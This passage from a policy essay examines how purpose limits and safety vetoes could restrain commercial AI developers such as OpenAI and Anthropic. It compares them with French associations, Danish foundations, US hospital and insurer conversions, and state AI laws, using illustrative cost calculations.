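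A lower threshold lets more people sue but doesn't strengthen their case. A shareholder who thinks directors delayed a profitable model for too long can invoke the duty just as well as one who thinks they released it too early. Most people buy shares to make money, so I doubt the second kind of plaintiff would be more common. Either kind would have to overcome the law's strong protection for informed and disinterested directors. Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but its business court first ruled on them in July 2026, in MPower, and the shareholders lost.

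People who own no shares cannot sue over the duty, even if directors ignore damage to outsiders that the law lets them consider. In the example of the model that might help someone make a biological weapon, four fifths of the expected damage would fall on outsiders.

It is unclear whether the ownership threshold would apply to OpenAI's separate rule on safety decisions. The threshold covers suits to enforce balancing, but under the safety rule directors must not balance. A small shareholder might argue that any shareholder can ask a court to enforce the certificate, while OpenAI would presumably answer that the rule only modifies the balancing duty, so the threshold applies. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it said that the company and groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust agreement, but it named no public official who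 could.

If a developer is listed, investors can also sue under securities law when they lose money because the company misled the market, and they don't need to own 2 per cent or $2 million of its shares. If a listed developer said that it monitored every dangerous test and its share price fell when this proved false, lawyers would probably file a case within days. But the investors would be suing to recover their losses, and a settlement would not necessarily make later tests safer.

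### Withdrawing a privilege, or going to court

The prefect has an advantage over all the American enforcers because the association has to bring the evidence. To keep its tax advantages for another five years, it submits its statutes and accounts, and the prefect can object if it submits too little. An association that disagrees must then take the state to court, usually without its tax advantages in the meantime. In California, by contrast, the state has to gather the evidence and persuade a judge, and OpenAI can keep training models while it does so.

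This works only because the association needs the privilege. OpenAI Group and Anthropic get no tax relief for being PBCs, so a state has none to take away. The OpenAI Foundation does have a tax exemption, but withdrawing it would hurt the charity that is supposed to supervise the business and leave the business largely untouched.

ProMarket proposed giving outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce a company's mission. It borrowed the idea from James Madison, who wanted the branches of American government to check each other through rival ambitions. The Musk case was a fair test of this idea, with mixed results. A lawsuit by a rival proved very effective at making documents public, but much less useful for getting a ruling on the company's purpose, partly because Musk had waited to sue and partly because the official with the best claim to speak for the public did not trust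 him. Shareholders also have incentives, but mainly financial ones.

Officials can also misuse this control. French officials' long resistance to the Jehovah's Witnesses often had little to do with whether the group kept to its purpose. A government that could withdraw something an AI company badly needed might use that threat to punish a company that refused a military contract or whose model annoyed a minister. The French protections against this are fairly modest. Officials can act only on narrow grounds, the group has a month to reply and can go before a judge afterwards, and it does not have to repay past benefits. The right to go before a judge was the protection that eventually helped the Witnesses.

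## What commercial growth does to a purpose limit

A purpose limit that suits a small laboratory may not hold once the laboratory earns billions. Purpose drift is a gradual move of an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose, with or without a change to its charter. It can happen in three ways:

- **Amendment:** the organisation changes its charter, as xAI did when it gave up its benefit corporation status.
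- **Loose reading:** the organisation keeps the wording but interprets it more freely. Not For Private Gain point out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. The mission it adopted is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.
- **Outgrowing:** the commercial body becomes so large that the body meant to restrain it can no longer do so. A committee of part-time directors may keep its veto while the cost of using it rises a hundredfold.

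Amending a purpose limit creates a written record, and officials or shareholders often receive notice of it. If an organization instead interprets the limit loosely, only its conduct shows it. Commercial activity can also outgrow the limit without anyone making a decision, so there may never be a moment when anyone could object. French prefects check both statutes and activities, which covers amendments and loose interpretations fairly well. French law has no rule for a cultural association that becomes a hundred times richer than its worship association, and it hardly needs one, because the worship association does not have to restrain anybody.

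### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Donors eventually gave about $130 million, which paid for researchers but not for the computing power that larger models needed. In 2019 OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

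The subsidiary capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. After Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

Later investors wanted the caps removed. In October 2024 they valued OpenAI at $157 billion and reportedly obtained a right to ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts OpenAI's late-2024 argument that it "must" change its structure to raise enough capital. OpenAI's board could still have refused, but its investors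 had made refusal very expensive, and OpenAI amended the limits it had outgrown.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the new one, and most of the last row below comes from it.

| Year | Structure | What the nonprofit gave up | What it received or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing | Full control, with no investors |
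| 2019 | Capped-profit subsidiary | Profits up to the caps | New capital, management control, all profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI |
| 2025 | PBC without caps | Management control outside safety and security, profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI | A 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, a right to more shares, the power to appoint directors and a safety veto |

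The result was much better for the nonprofit than OpenAI's first plan. In December 2024 the company had proposed a separate charity for health care, education and science, with no control over the business. Reports the next month put the charity's stake at about $30 billion, between 9 and 19 per cent of the company. In September 2025, Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. The company's rising value explains part of the increase in dollars, but the attorneys general required most of the improvements in control.

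Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps, and V the total that the company will ever pay out. Under the old structure the nonprofit would have received V − C once V passed C. It now receives 26 per cent of V. Leaving aside its small stake below the caps and its right to more shares, the old structure would have been worth more to it when

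V − C > 0.26 × V, which means V > 1.35 × C.

Suppose C is $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit gets $130 billion under the new structure, compared with almost nothing under the old one. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the real value of C, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. But the caps were meant for the case where AGI made its owners extraordinarily rich, and OpenAI removed them just as investors began to find that case plausible. According to Transformer, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

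The right to more shares makes up for some of this loss, but only if the share price rises tenfold. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this condition gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and could influence the committee that decides whether to delay a model.

### A foundation that grows faster than it spends

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than its giving. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026, it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, partly to help people whose jobs AI threatens (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026).

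By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, and its planned spending for the year was about 0.5 per cent of that. American law requires a private foundation to spend roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year, which here would be $10 billion, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The stake had gained about $70 billion in the eleven months since the reorganisation, or a little over $200 million a day, so the year's planned grants equalled about five days of growth.

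Some of this slowness is understandable. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, and giving away $10 billion well is difficult for a new organisation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Foundation's tax filing, says that it approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to December and has paid out hundreds of millions. The Foundation also cannot spend its shares directly. If it sold some, it would keep the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but the other shareholders could more easily gather the two-thirds vote that can remove them.

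*$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Foundation should spend much faster. Not For Private Gain agrees, and notes that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money the Foundation spends in 2040 will come too late to affect how AGI arrives.

The same campaigners question whether some of the grants replace spending by the business. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their memberships from company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant saved the company money. A French worship association that paid its sister association's bills would break the rules on transfers, but the Foundation's payment might well count as charity.

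### Anthropic's flotation and its fund

Anthropic had investors from the start, so it never had to convert a charity. Its market value has grown even faster than OpenAI's. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

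Zinner found in the final prospectus that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, about $67 billion a year, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic can still afford to be careful for a while. Mowshowitz calculated that it already had $131 billion on hand before the flotation. With the new money, it could cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. The flotation also turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing from Google and AMD into cash, which slightly reduces those suppliers' influence over the company. Anthropic could afford to delay one model by three months, but not to grow slowly for several years, and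 Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which started with 5 per cent of the company's shares, is supposed to turn some of this growth into giving. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the terms on which Anthropic's board may add up to 2 per cent at a time. The first milestone is a share price of $124.50, 50 per cent above the offer price, and the next two are $186.75 and about $280, each 50 per cent above the last. The closing price must have been above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. If the board added the maximum at all three milestones, the fund would hold roughly 11 per cent of a company worth about $5 trillion.

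This design reverses the usual problem, because the public's share rises as the company grows. The nonprofit's share would also have risen under OpenAI's old caps, and the nonprofit had a right to that money. Anthropic's board can decline to add the extra shares to its fund, so the fund has no right to them.

Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so Anthropic's board decides who receives the money until it approves a governance structure. The fund's shares may be donated or sold, but while the fund holds them, the company's accounts do not count them as outstanding. For now, Anthropic has set the shares aside but has not given them up. Because the fund is not a charity, attorneys general do not supervise its assets, although they do supervise those of the OpenAI Foundation.

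Anthropic chose a company over a charity because a company can give in more ways, such as paying groups of people directly, which is a reasonable advantage. Anthropic has also promised to publish more about the fund's governance. It could still create an independent board with its own duties, which would make the gift harder to take back.

### When a penalty stops working

Growth can also defeat a penalty that once worked. Suppose a body loses a tax advantage for five years if officials catch it breaking its purpose limit, and officials catch one breach in five. The expected loss is then

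0.2 × 5 × the yearly value of the advantage.

The congregation's donors save up to €99,000 a year in tax and, by assumption, would cut their gifts by that amount if they lost the relief. The congregation is tempted to open a bookshop that would make €8,000. The AI company in the comparison has $60 billion in annual revenue and receives a tax advantage worth $100 million a year for respecting a safety limit. It can earn an extra $900 million by releasing a model three months early.

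| | Congregation | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from breaking the limit | €8,000 | $900 million |
| Expected loss | €99,000 | $100 million |
| Total loss if officials are certain to notice | €495,000 | $500 million |

The congregation would be foolish to open the bookshop, but the company would profit from the early release even if officials were certain to notice. More inspection would not fix this, because the advantage the company would lose is too small.

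The same penalty could have deterred the company when it was smaller. The early release earns it 1.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. If that share stays the same, the expected loss of $100 million exceeds the profit only while revenue is below about $6.7 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's growth during the third quarter of 2026 at 45 per cent, which he considered disappointing. At that quarterly rate, a company would grow from $6.7 billion to $60 billion in about a year and a half, less than a third of the time between two French renewals.

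A fine that rises with revenue would keep pace with commercial growth better. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which for this company would be $1.8 billion. Officials would still have to catch at least half of all breaches to make an early release unprofitable. The example leaves out lawsuits, angry customers and staff who might resign, all of which could cost more than the tax advantage. A veto over releases does not depend on weighing penalties against profits, because a company earns nothing from a model it cannot release, however large the market.

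### Danish foundations

AI companies are too young to show what decades of growth do to a purpose. Denmark has much longer experience with nonprofit foundations that control large businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The founder gives up the shares permanently, and the foundation needs official approval to change its basic purposes.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owners. Foundations held their companies longer, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. This is good evidence that a nonprofit can control a successful business without selling it. It does not prove that foundation ownership causes the stability, because founders may choose this form for companies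 that are already solid.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier study by Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), bears more directly on OpenAI's overlapping boards. It followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for instance by how many people sat on both boards. Companies performed better where the separation was greater. The result is a correlation and covers only financial performance, but it weakens the argument that a foundation needs to share directors with its company to supervise it well.

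Neither study measured whether the foundations kept to a public purpose when it cost them money. Many would seldom face that choice, because their statutes make running the company part of the purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, must provide a stable basis for the Novo companies as well as support science. It owns about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital, close to the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI Group, but holds about three quarters of the votes. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to change the board's membership, and the chair and six other directors stepped down. A foundation can therefore overrule a very large company. But Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, so the dispute was about how to run the business better, not whether it should earn less.

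Danish foundations also grew in easier conditions. A brewery can pay for much of its expansion out of profits and does not usually need to raise $100 billion from outsiders within a few months.

### American hospitals and health insurers

Conversions of American nonprofits resemble OpenAI's reorganisation more closely. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) studied 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 and compared them with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among Medicare patients did not differ significantly between the groups after conversion, and the converting hospitals did not start treating fewer poor or minority patients.

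An older study, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), however, found that deaths rose in the first year or two after hospitals became for-profit, while profits went up and staffing went down. The harm was smaller in later years. The newer study covers a period when hospitals faced more public reporting of their quality.

Both studies suggest that a change of purpose need not cause lasting harm where outsiders can measure the service. Doctors have their own professional duties, inspectors visit hospitals, and everyone agrees on how to count deaths. AI safety has few measures that reliable, so a decline might go unnoticed for longer. Hospitals that convert are also often short of money and growing slowly, which makes them a poor comparison for OpenAI in 2025.

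Health insurers are a better comparison in one respect, because some of them dominated their markets. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, examined Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers that converted to for-profit status in 11 American states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, premiums rose by roughly 13 per cent, and its rivals raised theirs too. Conversion had little effect on premiums where the insurer's share was small. A nonprofit purpose seems to have restrained these insurers mainly where they had market power. If the same is true of AI, a purpose limit matters most for the largest developers, who also have the most to gain by weakening it.

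Blue Cross of California has the history most like OpenAI's. In the early 1990s this nonprofit insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to the public. State officials and consumer groups objected that the public had received nothing for the charity's assets. In 1996 the insurer completed its conversion and gave more than $3 billion to two new health foundations. The foundations still make grants, but neither controls the insurer, so the public recovered the money without keeping the charity's restraint on the business. The OpenAI Foundation got more in 2025, because it kept a safety veto as well as its shares.

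### The case for growth

Companies have a serious counterargument, that growth pays for the purpose. Growth helps Anthropic fund safety research. Anthropic also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, and it would have little influence of that kind without customers. OpenAI's argument is about charitable giving. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* pointed out that a new funding round had raised the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company above $180 billion.

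The reply is strongest on money. Even in its slow first year, the Foundation plans to spend more than seven times what OpenAI received in donations as a nonprofit. If OpenAI had refused outside capital in 2019, it would probably have become a minor laboratory, and other companies would have built the leading models without a charity overseeing them. The reply is also fairly strong on research, because testing the newest models requires access to them and money for computers.

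A large company's influence is harder to assess. It can set an example for competitors, but it also forces them to move faster, and it cannot easily lead by delaying its models when it owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

Growth also gives the charity its own reason to avoid delays. If postponing a model lowered OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times its planned grants for the year. A director could sincerely argue that this money would do more good by curing disease than the delay would by preventing harm. OpenAI's rule on safety decisions ought to exclude that argument, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But the director could present the lost grants as a loss to the mission. A small charity with no shares in the company would not have this reason to avoid a delay.

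## Whether a French-style split would work for an AI company

An AI developer that copied the French arrangement would split into a safety body and a commercial company that built and sold the models. The safety body's statutes would allow only safety work and minor activities directly connected with it. It would have tax advantages, and would lose them if it did anything else. It would also own its assets, keep its own accounts and give no money to the company. The two could share directors, as a worship association and a cultural association can. No French authority or AI company appears to have proposed this.

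The case for the split rests on five premises:

1. The law can define safety work narrowly enough to make it a body's only purpose.
2. Rules can keep the body's money apart from the company's.
3. The body can act independently.
4. Someone will enforce the limit.
5. The limit restrains the commercial company.

### Purpose, money, independence and enforcement

A clause that limited a body to testing other people's models for serious dangers would be nearly as easy to apply as the French definition of worship. A critic could object that it protects the wrong work, because the safety work that prevents harm every day, such as training and filtering, has to stay with the developer. But the company already has some reason to do that work well, since customers also dislike a model that lies or leaks their data. Its interests and the public's conflict most sharply when a test result threatens a launch,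 so the clause would still cover the work that most needs separating.

Money is harder to keep separate. A safety body also needs computing power and access to models, and the company can supply or withhold both without any payment appearing in the accounts. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, receives computing credits from the AI laboratories it works with, according to Tech Policy Press. The French transfer rules would not cover this, since they mainly restrict money leaving the worship association. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus, and proposes an irrevocable endowment for a new institute that would study AI companies and their incentives. An endowment would also suit a testing body. Donors can provide substantial funding too. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

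Independence depends largely on the terms of access. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. Under one of them, six people from the evaluator Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR also found it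 much more restrictive than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Anthropic has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic offered this access voluntarily and could presumably end it. A contract or statute could require better terms. The safety body would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw after a bad result.

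Enforcement would be fairly easy as long as the purpose stayed narrow. An official could notice that a testing body had started selling software without understanding biological weapons. The greater danger is that the enforcer gives way under pressure. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement, should its structure get in the way of a stock-market listing. A French prefect is less exposed to such pressure because Parliament fixed the purpose of worship associations, and a prefect cannot renegotiate it. A safety body's purpose would also need to be fixed by law so that its enforcer could not renegotiate it.

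### The limit binds only the safety body

France's exclusivity rule applies only to the worship association, so its sister cultural association could open a nightclub without breaching it. An exact copy of this split for an AI company would have the same gap. The company could still sell a dangerous model, because only the safety body would be barred from selling models.

To restrain the company, the law would need a further rule, such as one barring it from releasing a model until the safety body agrees. French law has no comparable rule.

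Separation could even remove an existing restraint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decide whether to deploy a model. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Judging whether a model is too dangerous to deploy is safety work, so under a strict split the officer would move to the safety body and the chief executive might decide alone. Researchers who raise safety concerns at product meetings would move too, and their former colleagues might assume that safety was no longer their responsibility.

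Supporters of the split could reply that people would believe a safety body with nothing to sell. If it warned that a model was dangerous, customers might wait, insurers might raise premiums, and an attorney general might look into the matter. The company also could not dismiss the people who gave the warning. But publicity takes time to have an effect, and a company can launch a model in an afternoon. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' work "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

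A better design would give the legal advantage to the company instead of the safety body. Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who choose to apply, and that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is closer to the French bargain than a tax-exempt safety body would be, because the company whose conduct matters would itself accept the limit.

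However, the advantage would have to be large. In the earlier example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, shareholders would gain more from the $900 million the company would earn by launching three months early than from complete protection against their expected loss of $500 million. Protection from lawsuits would also remove one of the few ways injured outsiders can act against a developer.

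*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluators with bank supervisors. A bank does not pay its supervisor directly. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk in the building and a right to publish can do none of this. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the subject, but the comparison is sound. It also shows that powers help only if someone uses them. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

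### One doubtful model under three designs

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has annual revenue of $60 billion, plans to launch its new model next week. Its testers again want three more months to investigate the weapons risk. This time a rival will launch a similar model in two weeks. Waiting would cost the company $900 million in sales and another $600 million from customers who switch to the rival, or $1.5 billion in total. As before, the risk is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the shareholders $50 billion and everyone else $200 billion.

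The rival makes it harder for even well-meaning directors to wait. If w is again the weight they give to a dollar of harm to outsiders, delay is better (in billions of dollars) when

0.01 × 50 + w × 0.01 × 200 > 1.5, which means w > 0.5.

With the rival, directors of a public benefit corporation need to give outsiders more than half the weight they give shareholders, compared with a fifth without it.

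The table compares three ways of organising the safety work. The budgets are illustrative.

| | Faithful copy | Ring-fenced accounts | Separate body with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Safety body beside a free company | One company with separate safety accounts | Safety body with an endowment and a right of access |
| Yearly budget | $60 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| Who pays | Donors, and the company if it wishes | The company | The endowment |
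| Who decides on the launch | The company's directors | The company's directors | The company's directors, subject to the body's veto |
| Who can appeal | Nobody | Shareholders with enough stock, in court | The company, or anyone who objects to an approval |
| Likely result | Launch next week | Launch next week | Delay of up to three months |

In the faithful copy of the French split, donors give $45 million and the company gives $15 million. This pays for 90 staff at $400,000 each and leaves $24 million for computing, security and offices. At the French rate of 66 per cent, tax relief on the donations would be worth about $30 million a year. Suppose the safety body's testers advise the company to wait and it launches anyway. Neither has broken a rule. The authorities could withdraw the tax relief only if the safety body strayed from its purpose, so only the safety body, which advised waiting,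 risks a penalty.

A company with ring-fenced accounts works like a mixed association. It sets aside 1 per cent of its revenue for safety, including $100 million a year for testing. Another three months of tests would cost about $25 million, which it can easily afford, and its testers already have the model. But the directors can still launch before the tests are finished, and Delaware law strongly protects informed and disinterested directors if a shareholder sues. If the directors later cut the testing budget to $50 million, the accounts would show it.

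The body with a veto needs a larger budget than the faithful copy because it has to judge evidence well enough to stop a launch. It spends $80 million on 200 staff, $50 million on computing and $20 million on security and lawyers. It needs security because its access to unreleased models makes it a target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

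If the endowment pays out 4 per cent a year, it has to be

$150 million / 0.04 = $3.75 billion.

That is a quarter of 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, or about a twentieth of what Anthropic's charitable fund was worth at the offer price. The company should give cash, or the body should sell the shares quickly. If the body kept them, a 5 per cent fall in their price after a veto would cost it more than a year's budget.

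The company must notify the body 30 days before a launch and give it the same models, results and access to staff that the company's own testers have. The 30 days start only when the company has handed everything over, as with the notices OpenAI must give California. The body can then forbid the launch for up to three months, with written reasons. The company can appeal to three outside experts, who must rule within 14 days, and the veto stands while they decide. Even if the company wins, it will have lost about $140 million in sales, plus any customers the rival gained.

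Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and review of a supervisor's decisions not to act. The safety body would lose nothing from a mistaken veto, so it might be too cautious, but it could also become too friendly with the company's staff. An employee who thinks the body has approved a dangerous model should therefore be able to appeal to the same three experts.

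The veto does not bind the rival. If both models are dangerous, delaying one removes only part of the risk. Let s be the share of the expected damage that the delay prevents. The $600 million goes to the rival and is not lost to society, so if the $900 million in lost sales roughly measures what customers lose by waiting, delay is worthwhile for society when

s × 0.01 × 250 > 0.9, which means s > 0.36.

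The veto is therefore worth using if it removes more than about a third of the danger. The veto could do harm if it sent customers to a rival with a more dangerous model, and a sensible body would take that into account.

### Legal forms for the veto

A contract is the quickest way to create the veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but accept that lasting oversight will need a statute. Writing the veto into the company's charter would make withdrawal harder. OpenAI Group and Anthropic already attach special powers to certain shares, and a new class of share, which several kinds of organisation could hold, could carry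 only the right to delay a release.

An American charity is the closest match for the tax advantages in the French model. A charity with only a few donors would usually be a private foundation. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, a private foundation, its insiders and its main donors may together generally hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, or 35 per cent if somebody unconnected with the foundation has effective control. A foundation above the limit owes tax of 10 per cent of the excess each year, and 200 per cent if it still has not sold the excess by the time the tax authority formally demands payment. It normally has five years to sell excess shares that it received as a gift.

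These limits should not affect the body with a veto. Even if the company gave the whole $3.75 billion in shares, the foundation would hold well under 2 per cent, and the limits do not apply below that threshold. It is less clear whether the special share would count as voting stock if it could delay a release but not elect directors. The limits would, however, prevent a private foundation from holding OpenAI Group as the OpenAI Foundation does. The OpenAI Foundation can own 26 per cent and appoint every director, presumably because it is not a private foundation.

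One exception lets a private foundation own an entire business. According to Bloomberg Tax, the foundation must generally own all the voting stock without having bought it, and the business must operate independently and pay over all its profits within 120 days of the end of the tax year. An AI company with outside investors could not give all its profits to a foundation, and a foundation's veto over the company's releases might breach the independence condition.

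A purpose trust gives its founders more freedom to write the rules, but Anthropic's trust would need several changes before it could do this job. The company's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that it may withhold information from the trustees for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers described as a failsafe. A trust with a veto would need full access to test results and the power to block any amendment. It would also need an enforcer outside the company, perhaps a university or another charity. Delaware's statute seems to let the trust agreement choose one, but it is unclear what tax advantage such a trust could lose.

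French law offers the *fonds de dotation*, or endowment fund. Under the *LOI n° 2008-776 du 4 août 2008 de modernisation de l'économie* (Légifrance, 2008), donors give it property irrevocably. The fund invests the property and spends the income on work in the general interest, or gives the income to another nonprofit for such work. A commercial company may found one, according to a guide by the French Olympic committee, CNOSF (2021). In return for founders' freedom, the fund must send its accounts to the authorities every year, according to the *Guide pratique des fonds de dotation* (2025).

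The fund's work must be in the general interest as tax law defines it. The finance ministry's website, economie.gouv.fr, lists conditions that include non-profit activity, disinterested management and not operating for a narrow circle of people. A fund that tested only its founder's models might fail the last condition, because the founder would be the main beneficiary. Testing several companies' models and publishing the results would be safer.

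The fund's founders would also have to ban shared directors themselves. A minister told the deputy Marland-Militello that a fund's management can still count as disinterested when the fund has the same leaders as the association it supports.

The authorities can also suspend an endowment fund for six months, renewable twice, while a court may be considering its dissolution. The Conseil d'État (2024) described this as a way to stop a fund from operating when, for instance, its work is not in the general interest. If the fund held a veto, a suspension could either free the company from it or block all the company's launches for up to 18 months. The company's charter would have to specify who could decide during a suspension.

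France's closest equivalent to the Danish foundations is the *fonds de pérennité*, which the PACTE law of 2019 created. It receives a company's shares irrevocably and must use them to support the company's long-term economic survival, though it may also pay for work in the general interest. It is therefore poorly suited to hold a safety veto, because a delay that protected the public might threaten the company's survival.

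### Regulating the activity whatever the company's form

These legal forms restrain only companies that accept them. A law on AI development can apply to any developer, and a company cannot escape it by changing its charter, which is how xAI escaped its duties as a benefit corporation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours rules that cover all of a developer's activities, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Such rules would work the same way whether or not the safety staff had a separate employer.

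Three American states have laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

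None of these laws would clearly stop the launch of the doubtful model. SB 53 would help if the company had promised to finish the tests first in its safety framework, which it writes itself. New York's reporting duty would apply only after an incident, and the model would earn back a $1 million fine in about two and a half hours. An Illinois auditor might criticise the launch months later. As the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

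The federal government has nevertheless held back models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in June 2026 it in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Lawfare reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The government restrained two competitors at once, which no charter can do, but a developer could hardly have known in advance what would trigger a restriction or how to appeal it.

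Lawfare describes a more orderly model, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American securities brokers. Every firm in the industry must join and help fund it. The organisation writes and enforces rules with the force of law, and a government agency can direct it or veto its actions. If such a body made both companies in the example wait for the same tests, the first would no longer lose customers worth $600 million to the rival. Its cost of waiting would fall back to $900 million, and directors who gave outsiders only a little more than a fifth of the weight they gave shareholders would again choose to delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues seek a similar result by contract, with stops that take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed.

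Regulation has its own weaknesses. It might not reach a foreign rival, and a developer might challenge an American licensing rule on free-speech grounds. Government bodies can also be short-lived. The Technology Policy Institute notes that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it.

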